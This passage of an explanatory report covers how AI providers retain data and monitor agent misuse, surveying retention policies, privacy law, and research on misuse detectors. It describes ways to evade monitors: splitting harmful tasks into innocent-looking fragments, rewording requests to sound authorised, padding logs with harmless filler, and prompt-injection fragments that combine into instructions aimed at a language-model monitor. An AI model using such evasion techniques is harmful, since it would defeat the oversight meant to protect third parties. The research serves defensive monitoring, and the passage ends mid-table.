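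A provider can keep some history of an account without keeping the text of its requests. OpenAI treats the results of its classifiers as metadata, and it can restrict a zero data retention (ZDR) customer whose suspicious activity passes a threshold. A running count of alerts will catch someone who repeatedly triggers the classifiers, but it will miss someone whose individual requests never trigger them.

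OpenAI compensates for the limits of zero data retention (ZDR) with stricter cyber safeguards when a request arrives. Any customer can temporarily lose access over suspicious traffic, but OpenAI also checks ZDR customers' requests one at a time and may return an error for a single suspicious request, even partway through the model's answer. A security team that uses ZDR would probably face more interruptions to lawful work, because these checks use less context.

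ZDR also has exceptions. OpenAI may make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, and then keep their content in encrypted logs that people read only if the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. OpenAI promises advance written notice in both cases, which is fair to honest customers but also gives anyone misusing the model time to stop before OpenAI starts keeping their content.

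### Anthropic's retention rule and its retreat

Anthropic began requiring data retention for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, the latest being Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The rule applies wherever a customer uses them, including on other companies' clouds. For instance, a customer must agree to share the data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google Cloud.

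Anthropic cites two kinds of misuse as reasons for keeping text. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. The other is a long campaign, such as espionage or data extortion. Campaigns are the stronger reason, because a provider might catch hundreds of near-identical prompts by counting refusals but can't reconstruct a series of innocent-looking tasks that way. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic adds that it cannot easily spot stolen credentials unless it can see abnormal behaviour. Retention can therefore protect the customer as well as outsiders.

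Many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR until the new system is ready. Retention for 30 days is still the default, though CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the change as a reversal. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary exemption, including in response to misuse.

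### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed its own compromise, a system called Private Safety Processing, a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it is meant to work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

1. The customer's prompts and the model's responses stay in storage that the customer controls. In another version, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
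2. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related interactions together. They look for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
3. The systems discard the data after the analysis, according to OpenAI's policy newsletter, and keep only a narrow signal about any abuse they find.
4. OpenAI staff see the category and severity of an alert, but none of the text behind it. The customer gets the full alert.
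5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to share some of them with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse so that staff can check them. American law requires the company to report such images.

The customer still has to trust OpenAI's software not to copy the text or put more into the signal than the company has promised, because software can't look for a pattern in encrypted text without decrypting it somewhere. When OpenAI announced the system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not yet check the central claim. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper, but a white paper can only describe the design. A customer would need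 an independent inspection or some proof from the hardware to know that the running system matches the design.

Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses that kind of proof in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. The talk covers confidential computing, in which a processor shields data from the machine's operator while working on it. A related technique, remote attestation, lets the hardware produce a signed statement of which program it is running. That statement would give a customer better evidence than a promise in a contract, but it wouldn't show that the program is harmless, and each software update creates a new program to check. Tetali lists updates and appeals among the unsolved problems.

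OpenAI also gives up the ability to open a session when an alert indicates severe cyber misuse, so it can't check whether the account belongs to a thief or to a hired tester whose client asked for the attack. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who thinks Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia thinks OpenAI's design is feasible but hard to verify, and notes that any system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time.

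Anthropic's newer system leaves more of the review to the customer. Its software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and sends the flags to the customer's own staff, without an Anthropic employee needing to review them. This seems sensible for a large bank, where the most likely offender is one dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen key, and where the security team wants to know. It would be useless against a customer like MiniMax's shell company, since the flags would go to the offenders. Both designs therefore depend on the provider choosing eligible customers well, or on its other safeguards still catching the bad ones. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to customers with the temporary ZDR exemption.

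### Other ways to see less

A provider can have a model read the raw log and show staff only a summary. In the system Sumers and colleagues designed to monitor computer use, a model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries into an overview of usage. A reviewer can learn that an account clicked on thousands of adverts without reading the emails that were also open. But the reviewer depends on the model to include what matters, and a summary can easily leave out a detail such as a server address that might connect the account to a known attacker.

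Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, reveals even less about any one person. It uses a model to extract the topic and other features of each conversation, groups similar conversations, and writes a description of each group without private details. It discards groups that are too small, and analysts browse the remaining groups instead of the conversations. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no individual conversation broke a rule. Anthropic later used Clio for research on how people work with Claude, and came to rely more on hierarchical summaries, of the kind Sumers and colleagues describe, to monitor agents. The minimum group size protects privacy but also hides lone attackers, so a tool like Clio is good at finding new kinds of widespread abuse but poor at finding one dangerous account.

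For its most permissive cyber model, Google Cloud turns prompts and responses into anonymised "shingles", which in computing usually means short overlapping runs of words. Software can compare shingles to detect repeated text. An attacker who rewords each request would presumably produce fewer matches.

Restricting which employees can open a log weakens detection the least, because software still scans everything. But if reviewers open only what the software flags, they won't find the misuse it misses. Access rules also don't protect the log from a court order, and they offer limited protection against an intruder.

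### What the law allows

In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to process personal data. The most likely basis for misuse monitoring is the company's "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the company must have a lawful purpose, the processing must be necessary for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Preventing cyberattacks easily qualifies as a lawful purpose. Necessity is harder to show, and systems such as Private Safety Processing may make it harder still, because a regulator could ask why a company keeps readable text for 30 days if a less intrusive method works as well.

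Agents complicate the legal position because their logs contain data about third parties. A provider can't rely on its contract with a user to justify storing an email from the user's friend, because the friend isn't a party to that contract. The GDPR requires a further justification for storing data about health, religion and some other subjects, which an agent with access to an inbox will come across constantly. It also limits decisions made solely by automated systems, which matters when a provider bans someone. OpenAI lets API customers store their data in Europe only if they have one of its restricted-logging arrangements, such as ZDR.

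American law focuses more on disclosure. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the content of customers' communications. The exceptions include consent, protection of the provider's rights or property, and emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. These exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it, so the company often decides whether to tell the police about a user. Courts have not settled how far the act covers chatbots.

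The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so a provider that reads its own logs to enforce its own terms is not carrying out a state search. That can change if the government compels or directs the search, because courts may then treat the company as an agent of the government. The law on reporting child abuse images avoids this problem partly by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to look for them. A law that ordered AI providers to scan every conversation for signs of crime would be much easier to challenge.

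Courts also disagree about what police may do with an automated flag. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee looking at them. A federal appeals court ruled that the police needed a warrant to open the attachments, because doing so meant seeing more than Google had seen. Other appeals courts have allowed similar searches. The reasoning in *Wilson* suggests that police would need a warrant to read a conversation that only a classifier had processed.

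Bank customers have less protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that they have no Fourth Amendment interest in records a bank keeps about them, because they gave the bank the information. Congress restored some privacy two years later by requiring federal agencies to follow set procedures to obtain such records, but banks can still report suspected crimes without telling the customer. Courts probably would not extend all of this to AI. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Miller* rule to long-term records of a mobile phone's location because they reveal so much about a person's life, and months of conversations with a chatbot would often reveal more.

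### Government requests for user data

A government can demand any data that a provider stores. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of these requests for the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* also gives the number of requests for the first half of 2026. Numbers in brackets are requests that led the company to disclose data.

| Type of request | OpenAI, July to December 2025 | OpenAI, January to June 2026 | Anthropic, July to December 2025 |
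|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and payment information | 224 (146) | 620 | 20 (7) |
| Content, such as prompts and responses | 75 (62) | 146 | 2 (2) |
| Emergency | 10 (1) | 28 | 0 |

These counts leave out US national security orders, which companies may report only in wide ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in that half-year, which is very few for a service with around a billion users. But the number of requests it received rose from 309 to 794 in the next six months. A short retention period doesn't always protect a user, because an American agency can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts. Under ZDR, the company would have no past content to preserve.

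### Civil-liberties objections

In a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian group, Hannaford (2026) argues that people will stop exploring ideas with AI if they think the state may be reading. Hannaford opposes Canada's Bill C-22, which would let police obtain subscriber information on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than reasonable belief. The bill could also make electronic services retain metadata. The report recommends requiring a warrant for all state access to personal data and limiting that access to serious, imminent and credible threats.

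A provider could accept nearly all of this and still monitor accounts, since Hannaford's main target is the government. It could scan for misuse, ban offenders, and require a warrant before giving the police anything, except in an emergency. But the provider's access and the government's can't be fully separated. A government can ask for logs that a company keeps for its own safety work, and a later law can lower the standard for asking.

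Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that the data these agents collect, and the companies that hold it, may become targets for exploitation. Shorter retention and customer-held keys reduce that danger. Providers can answer that deleting everything would leave other people exposed, including the organisations whose networks GTG-20006 attacked. That is a good reason to keep some records of agents that can break into computers, but a much weaker reason to keep personal conversations, such as one about a divorce.

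Consumers have the fewest options. Neither ZDR nor Private Safety Processing covers ordinary ChatGPT plans, although people probably confide more in a personal chatbot than in a company's coding tool. The difference is partly practical, because a business has a security team that can look into an alert about an employee, while the full alert about an individual customer would go to the person under suspicion.

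## Turning agent activity into warning signals

Providers have to search agent logs for the few accounts that deserve a closer look. Software has to do the first pass, and it can evaluate a single action, a whole session or everything an account has done. A wider scope includes more evidence, but also more harmless activity, which can hide the misuse.

### Words or actions

A chatbot produces only text, so harmful words and harmful conduct are nearly the same thing. An agent also reads text that other people wrote and then acts. If it opens an email telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the words are harmful whether or not the agent obeys.

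*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by researchers at Oxford, compared monitors that judge words with monitors that judge actions, using about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool result such as an email contained a malicious instruction. The set also included harmless tasks, and transcripts in which the agent refused to comply. The study tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them general-purpose language models with different prompts.

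One of their measures was AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one harmful and one harmless transcript at random, and the AUC is the chance that the monitor gives the harmful one the higher suspicion score. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. These are the results for four of the monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, split tasks | AUC, injected instructions |
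|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Everything so far | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Quotations that a first model picks out | The quoted evidence | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Everything so far | The intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The last monitor did no better than chance on injected instructions, probably because the harmless transcripts contained the same malicious text. They differed only in that the agent had ignored it. At every threshold, this monitor flagged at least 63% of those harmless transcripts. Telling it to judge the agent's action instead fixed the problem and barely reduced its performance on split tasks.

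This difference matters to a company that bans accounts, because a monitor that reacts to words would raise alerts about customers who had only received a malicious email. Monitoring the agent's actions instead avoids most of those alerts. When an agent does cause harm, an investigator still has to establish whether the user or an outsider was steering it.

### Early flags and refused requests

A monitor with a high AUC can separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones but may still raise the alarm too early or too late. The Oxford team therefore marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker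 at message 68. A flag anywhere from message 25 to 68 counts as well timed, while a flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

The monitors did much worse on this test. When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, the better monitors flagged over 90% of the split tasks at some point, but the best of them first flagged a task inside the window only half the time. Even that figure is inflated, because the team chose the thresholds using the same transcripts. When the team fixed the thresholds beforehand, the timing scores on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

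Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The team examined 21 of them and found that they often marked preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Some missed the window only narrowly, since starting it four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points.

An early flag may interrupt lawful work if it stops the agent, but it does little damage and may even help if it only adds a note to the account's history. The harm window is therefore a better test of a real-time filter than of account review.

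The benchmark also includes transcripts that match a harmful one up to the first harmful step, which the agent refuses to take. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models. The Oxford team counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong.

A refused request is still evidence about the user when a provider reviews an account. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated attempts to get round refusals among the signs of misuse. A provider could reasonably keep two records, one of what its agents did and one of what the user tried to make them do. If it merges them into a single score, a curious user with five refusals might get the same score as someone whose agent broke into a network.

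The benchmark probably overstates how well the monitors perform. Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' completions and simulated the tool results that followed, and in the main tests nobody was trying to fool the monitors. Language models also marked where the harm began in the split tasks. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time, so the position of the window is uncertain.

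### Condensing long runs

Even monitors that judge the right thing can miss dangerous actions in long transcripts. Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. *Classifier context rot* reports that Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Reminding the models of their task at intervals helped somewhat. Newer models may do better, but attackers can easily lengthen a transcript with harmless activity.

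Anthropic's answer for computer use, the feature that lets Claude operate a screen, was to shorten the material first. Before launching the feature in October 2024, Anthropic had found that it could help people generate and distribute spam. The summaries of summaries that Sumers and colleagues designed, a method they call hierarchical summarization, feed a review process with five steps:

1. A model reads one interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
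2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It reports on the different kinds of use and the harm they might do, and cites the interactions that best illustrate each point.
3. The model assigns the activity to a harm tier, using written guidance with examples. Its instructions also tell it to flag plainly harmful use that the guidance doesn't mention.
4. A human reviewer reads the reports in the worrying tiers. If the reviewer agrees that there may be a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others.
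5. If the originals confirm the violation, Anthropic acts against the account.

Without the citations in step 2, a reviewer would have to trust the model's account of hundreds of sessions. The random sample guards against a model that cites only what supports its conclusion.

Anthropic's staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These are good results for a model from 2024, but they cover only the first step. Staff also compared the harm tiers with reviewers' judgments and adjusted the prompts to improve agreement, but Sumers and colleagues give no figures for this.

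An error rate of 2% matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. At that rate, an account with 500 interactions would have about ten incomplete summaries. These gaps would hardly affect the detection of a click farm, which repeats the same conduct hundreds of times, but they could seriously hinder the detection of an attack that only one of the 500 sessions reveals.

The instruction to look beyond the written guidance proved useful, as the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the guidance had not described. Otherwise, the system found little serious misuse in its early months. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst conduct was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

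### Keeping the most suspicious messages

Summaries join an account's sessions by compressing everything it does. Another way to join sessions is to keep only the activity that looks suspicious. Defences that remember a user's earlier requests in this way are called stateful.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) first measured how much an attacker gains when a system has no memory. The researchers wrote 50 dangerous biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly. The researchers then had a weak model without safeguards split each question into harmless-looking parts, send the parts to GPT-5 and combine the answers. This raised the share of correct answers to 50.6%.

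A filter that read one prompt at a time detected these fragments less reliably than ordinary jailbreak prompts (AUC 0.76 versus 0.89), even after training on the same kind of attack. The researchers then tried two kinds of memory. The simpler one kept up to 100 of the user's most recent prompts. It worked when about half the prompts were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out.

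The second kind scored every prompt for suspicion and kept up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones, however old they were. A model then read those prompts together and judged the user. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but with a much smaller model it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. So the memory helps little unless the model reading it can work out how the prompts are related. Innocent filler still increased false positives with every judge tested.

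Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested a similar idea on attacks spread over roughly 20 to 40 sessions. The test set, CSTM-Bench, has 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of them designed to resemble attacks. Azarafrooz gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three views of each scenario: one session at a time, the full log, or a memory of the 50 messages ranked most surprising.

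In a second round, another model rewrote the sessions that the one-session monitor had flagged. It made the requests sound like authorised work but kept details such as file paths and web addresses. It tried up to six times to get each session past the monitor.

| View | Attacks caught | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms, ordinary scenarios | False alarms, scenarios resembling attacks |
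|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-message memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full log did surprisingly badly, given that it contains everything the memory does and more. Even the longest log took up less than 15% of the text the model could read at once. Azarafrooz argues that the harmless material, which made up most of the log, outweighed the evidence. After the rewriting, the model with the full log missed six attacks that it had caught when it read the same sessions one by one.

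The numbers are too small to rank the three views with confidence, and Azarafrooz says the margins of error overlap. All the scenarios are synthetic, and Claude models did both the rewriting and the judging. But the result agrees with *Classifier context rot* on the main point, that giving a monitor more to read can make it perform worse.

Limiting what the monitor reads can also improve security, because prompt injection can manipulate a monitor that is itself a language model. Azarafrooz included attacks whose fragments look harmless in separate sessions but form an instruction to the monitor when combined in one log. A short memory is less likely to contain all the fragments.

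### Magnet and the account's inventory

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) argues that ranking messages by suspicion is the wrong approach. A login page looks like ordinary web design until the same person also has a deceptive email to go with it, so a system that must decide immediately whether to remember the page will often discard it.

Splitting up an attack helped the attacker in an initial experiment of 1,080 runs across nine models. The attacker obtained at least half of what a harmful task required in 18.7% of runs when requesting all its parts in a single prompt, 26% when spreading them over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when spreading them over separate sessions. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not meaningfully more vulnerable to the split version.

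Magnet, their detector, records what the account has obtained and ignores the reasons the user gave. It works in four steps:

1. Experts write a list of capabilities, such as a working form that captures passwords, and specify which of them each type of attack requires.
2. After each session, a language model reads only the agent's output and marks each capability on the list 1 if the session produced it and 0 if it didn't. The result is a row of ones and zeros, called a binary vector.
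3. Magnet combines the new row with the account's earlier ones using the logical operation OR. A capability stays at 1 in the account's inventory if any session ever produced it.
4. Magnet flags the account when the inventory contains at least *k* of the *n* capabilities that some attack requires. The provider chooses *k*.

Suppose an attack needs four capabilities, A to D, and the provider flags accounts at three out of four.

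| Session | A | B | C | D | Account's inventory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 of 4 |
| 2, unrelated work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, B | 2 of 4 |
| 4, repeats session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A, B, D | 3 of 4, flagged |

The innocent filler in session 2 doesn't help the attacker because it removes nothing from the inventory. The repetition in session 4 doesn't add to it, and the order and timing of the sessions make no difference.

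Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately, and the other kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks, following the design of CSTM-Bench. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, recall is the share of real misuse that the detector flags, and F1 is an average of the two that is low if either is low. Magnet's precision below is calculated from its recall and F1.

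| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20-message memory | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Joining sessions by either method raised recall greatly, and Magnet's lead over the memory is small by comparison. If about half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, its lead of three percentage points in recall amounts to about five scenarios. The precision figures come from a test set with a far higher share of attacks than real traffic, so a provider couldn't expect the same precision in practice.

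Magnet had a clearer advantage in a test with repeated messages. The researchers copied the messages of one attack session many times to crowd the other sessions out of the memory. At 25 copies, the memory detector's recall was 43%, down from 59%, while Magnet's was 66%. But the memory detector did slightly better than Magnet at 15 copies, and with only 100 attacks in the sample, differences of several points could be due to chance. Magnet's recall ranged from 62% to 73%. Copies can't remove anything from an inventory, so this variation presumably comes from the model that reads the sessions.

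The tests of Magnet cover only two kinds of harm: phishing and making an incendiary weapon. Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, so a new method would go unnoticed until someone updated the list of parts. The tests also cover only attackers who use one user ID and don't adapt to the detector. Isak and Dressman suggest replacing the user ID with something harder to get many of, such as a payment card or a device, but the detector would then falsely match people who share a card or device.

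The permanent inventory could also be a problem for honest customers. A web developer may build login forms one month, write code that sends email the next, and draft password-reset messages the month after. All of this stays in the inventory, so the longer an honest account exists, the more likely it is to reach the threshold. A provider could let old entries expire, but that would also help attackers who spread their work over a long period.

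On the other hand, an inventory is tiny and contains none of the customer's text. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days could keep the inventory, a row of ones and zeros, for longer and so have a record of the first steps of a slow attack. However, once the prompts were deleted, an investigator could no longer check whether the model had marked those early sessions correctly.

Isak and Dressman's strongest argument for examining output is that a user can easily give a false reason for a request. Azarafrooz's rewriting test supports this, because many attacks escaped detection once the requests sounded authorised. Azarafrooz prefers to examine requests because they reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Both points are right, which suggests using requests to decide which sessions to watch while they run, and output to decide which accounts to investigate.

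### Rules and behaviour

Banks use both fixed rules and behavioural systems, which learn what is unusual for a customer or a group of similar customers. The fixed rules can be elaborate. In an example from FFIEC, a bank screens all retail customers with one rule, then applies finer rules to those who receive direct deposits.

Magnet is essentially a rule-based system, but it uses a language model where a bank's software would read an amount. The closest AI counterpart to the behavioural kind is a detector that learns what ordinary traffic looks like. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes one that looks for customers trying to copy a model through its API. It needs no examples of attacks, so it may catch new methods. It can also disrupt legitimate customers whose work looks odd, so the paper recommends cautious thresholds and human review before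 any enforcement.

Comparing an account with similar customers depends on choosing the right group. A security firm's agents scan networks and test passwords all day, which would look alarming compared with a marketing agency's activity but normal compared with another security firm's. Providers can also use what they learn from vetting customers to choose the group. But an attacker who passes vetting as a security firm will be compared with accounts that routinely do the same things, so the attack is less likely to stand out.

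In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, encourages banks to move away from relying on rules. It blames imprecise, "drag net" rules for many low-quality reports to the authorities. It accepts that a newer system may miss some activity that the old one would have flagged as suspicious, as long as the newer system produces better leads.

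When a rule raises an alert, an analyst can immediately see why, even if the reason is crude. The reason is harder to state when a model has combined many weak signs, and the Wolfsberg Group suggests having language models write an explanation for the investigator. Anthropic's usage reports already do something similar. But a fluent explanation may not give the true reason for the alert, so the links to the original interactions are more useful than the explanation. Magnet's alerts are much easier to check because each one names the attack and the capabilities that the account has accumulated.

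RegTech Analyst's *Wolfsberg calls for smarter suspicious activity monitoring* summarises the Wolfsberg Group's case for combining three methods: rules for well-defined risks, models trained on labelled cases for crimes with clear past examples, and anomaly-detection models, which need no labels, for crimes nobody has seen yet. The same division would make sense for AI providers, who know enough about phishing to write rules for it but probably know much less about what people will try with always-on agents.

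### Signals that need no content

Some warning signs don't require reading anything the customer wrote. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) proposes alerts for unusual access times and volumes of use. Zhang and colleagues add oversized requests and "tool-call storms", in which an agent calls its tools in rapid bursts. Neither source tests these signals. They matter most for customers with zero data retention.

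Time of day is probably a weaker warning signal for agents than for people. A bank may find it odd if a customer who always shops in the afternoon starts making transfers at 4 a.m., but it is normal for agents to run overnight. A burst of tool calls is also hard to interpret because it may come from an attack, a software test or a badly written loop.

Content-free signals work best when many accounts act together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, which wouldn't stand out. But DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

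Anthropic also relied on the text of the prompts. Only the text could show that the accounts were sending variations of the same prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same few abilities. The operators mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An attacker can also reduce coordination, for instance by varying the timing and using separate payment cards, though this makes a large campaign slower and more expensive.

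Within a single session, metadata is much weaker evidence. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes detectors trained to recognise sessions in which an attacker had tampered with the inputs or outputs of an agent's tools. One version used only which tools the agent called, the length of the responses and a numerical code for each call's inputs. Its AUC was about 0.64, not far above chance. Versions that used the text of the calls and responses scored 0.89 or more.

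The metadata detector had scored far better on an easier test, with an AUC of 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. It had apparently memorised which tools went with which tasks, and those associations were useless on new tasks. A provider should be wary of any high score from such a test, since attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the training data.

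Zavrak's detectors were designed to catch attacks on agents, not misuse by customers, so the exact figures may not carry over. The reason for the gap probably does. A tampered session can call the same tools in the same order as a normal one, and an agent that copies files for a thief may leave nearly the same metadata as one that makes a backup. A provider without access to the text therefore has a fair chance of noticing a network of thousands of accounts, but a poor chance of noticing one careful intruder.

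Metadata can also reveal sensitive information about a customer. Some services use a router, a program that reads each request and chooses a model to answer it. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) points out that the choice of model then depends on the content, so a log of which model answered can hint at the topic even when the service stores none of the text. The paper's sensitive categories include self-harm, sex and harassment. A provider that monitors only metadata still needs to limit how long it keeps the records and who can read them.

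## Setting the alert threshold

The alert threshold sets how strong the signs of misuse must be before a detector raises an alert. If it is too low, reviewers spend their time on honest customers, and if it is too high, they miss offenders. The choice is hard mainly because misuse is rare, so even a detector that is nearly always right in tests can produce alerts that are nearly all false when it monitors real customers.

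### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and people are misusing 1,000 of them. These numbers are only illustrative. The provider screens every account once with Magnet, the detector that keeps an inventory of what each account has obtained. Magnet had a recall of 75% and an F1 of 84% on 336 scenarios, a set that Isak and Dressman call balanced. If that means half were attacks, Magnet's false-positive rate (the share of legitimate accounts it flags) follows in four steps:

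1. There were 168 attacks, and Magnet caught 75% of them, or 126.
2. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With an F1 of 0.84 and a recall of 0.75, precision comes to about 95.5%.
3. If 126 correct flags were 95.5% of all flags, Magnet raised 132 flags, and 6 were wrong.
4. Six wrong flags among 168 harmless scenarios is a false-positive rate of about 3.6%.

At these rates, Magnet would flag 750 of the 1,000 misused accounts and about 357,000 of the 9,999,000 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are misused, would be about 0.2%. Precision was 95.5% in the test because half the scenarios were attacks, whereas here only one account in 10,000 is misused.

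*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* avoids F1 for this reason and reports how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless transcripts. A 10% limit would be far too loose here, since it would allow a monitor to flag about a million legitimate accounts.

The 3.6% false positive rate is also uncertain, because six errors in 168 cases are consistent with a true rate from about 1.6% to 7.6%, or between 160,000 and 760,000 innocent accounts flagged. The harmless scenarios may have been unusually hard, because they included failed attack attempts as well as ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But the rate would have to be far lower for half of Magnet's flags to be correct. Magnet could flag only 750 legitimate accounts, or about one in 13,000, and a test with 168 harmless scenarios is much too small to show whether a detector is that good.

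### Adding a second check

A provider can send the flagged accounts to a slower and more careful check, such as a stronger model that reads the sessions behind each flag. Suppose this check correctly flags 95% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would leave about 710 of the 750 misused accounts and about 3,570 of the 357,000 legitimate accounts flagged. Reviewers would then have about 4,300 cases, and one in six would be real misuse. Together, the two checks would catch 71% of all misused accounts, slightly fewer than Magnet alone.

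Figures from banking give a rough idea of how much staff time the second check saves. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) estimates that a bank needs 20 minutes to decide whether a case merits a suspicious activity report (SAR), and another 25 minutes to record a decision not to file one. If AI providers took equally long, reviewing every account that Magnet flagged would take about 268,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 150 people. The second check would reduce this to about 2,900 hours, or a year's work for fewer than two people.

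Those times are probably too low, because FinCEN lacked data on reviewing alerts and assembling cases and left that work out. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, from a group of financial trade associations, gives 21.41 staff hours for each report filed, against an official estimate of 1.98. As Bank Policy Institute (2024) explains, the surveyed banks divided the yearly hours of all their SAR-related staff by the number of reports, so the figure includes time spent on alerts that didn't lead to a report. At that rate, finding 710 offenders would take about 15,000 hours, or eight or nine people. The banks want lighter rules, so they have a reason to overestimate, but a large provider could afford even that many staff.

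The saving is much smaller if the two checks make the same mistakes. The full saving depends on the second check keeping its 1% error rate among the accounts Magnet has already flagged, which are the ones that look most like attacks. In the worst case, the second check would wrongly flag 1% of all legitimate accounts, about 100,000, all of which Magnet had also flagged, so it would repeat 28% of Magnet's errors. The hours below use FinCEN's times.

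| Share of Magnet's false flags that the second check repeats | Cases for reviewers | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
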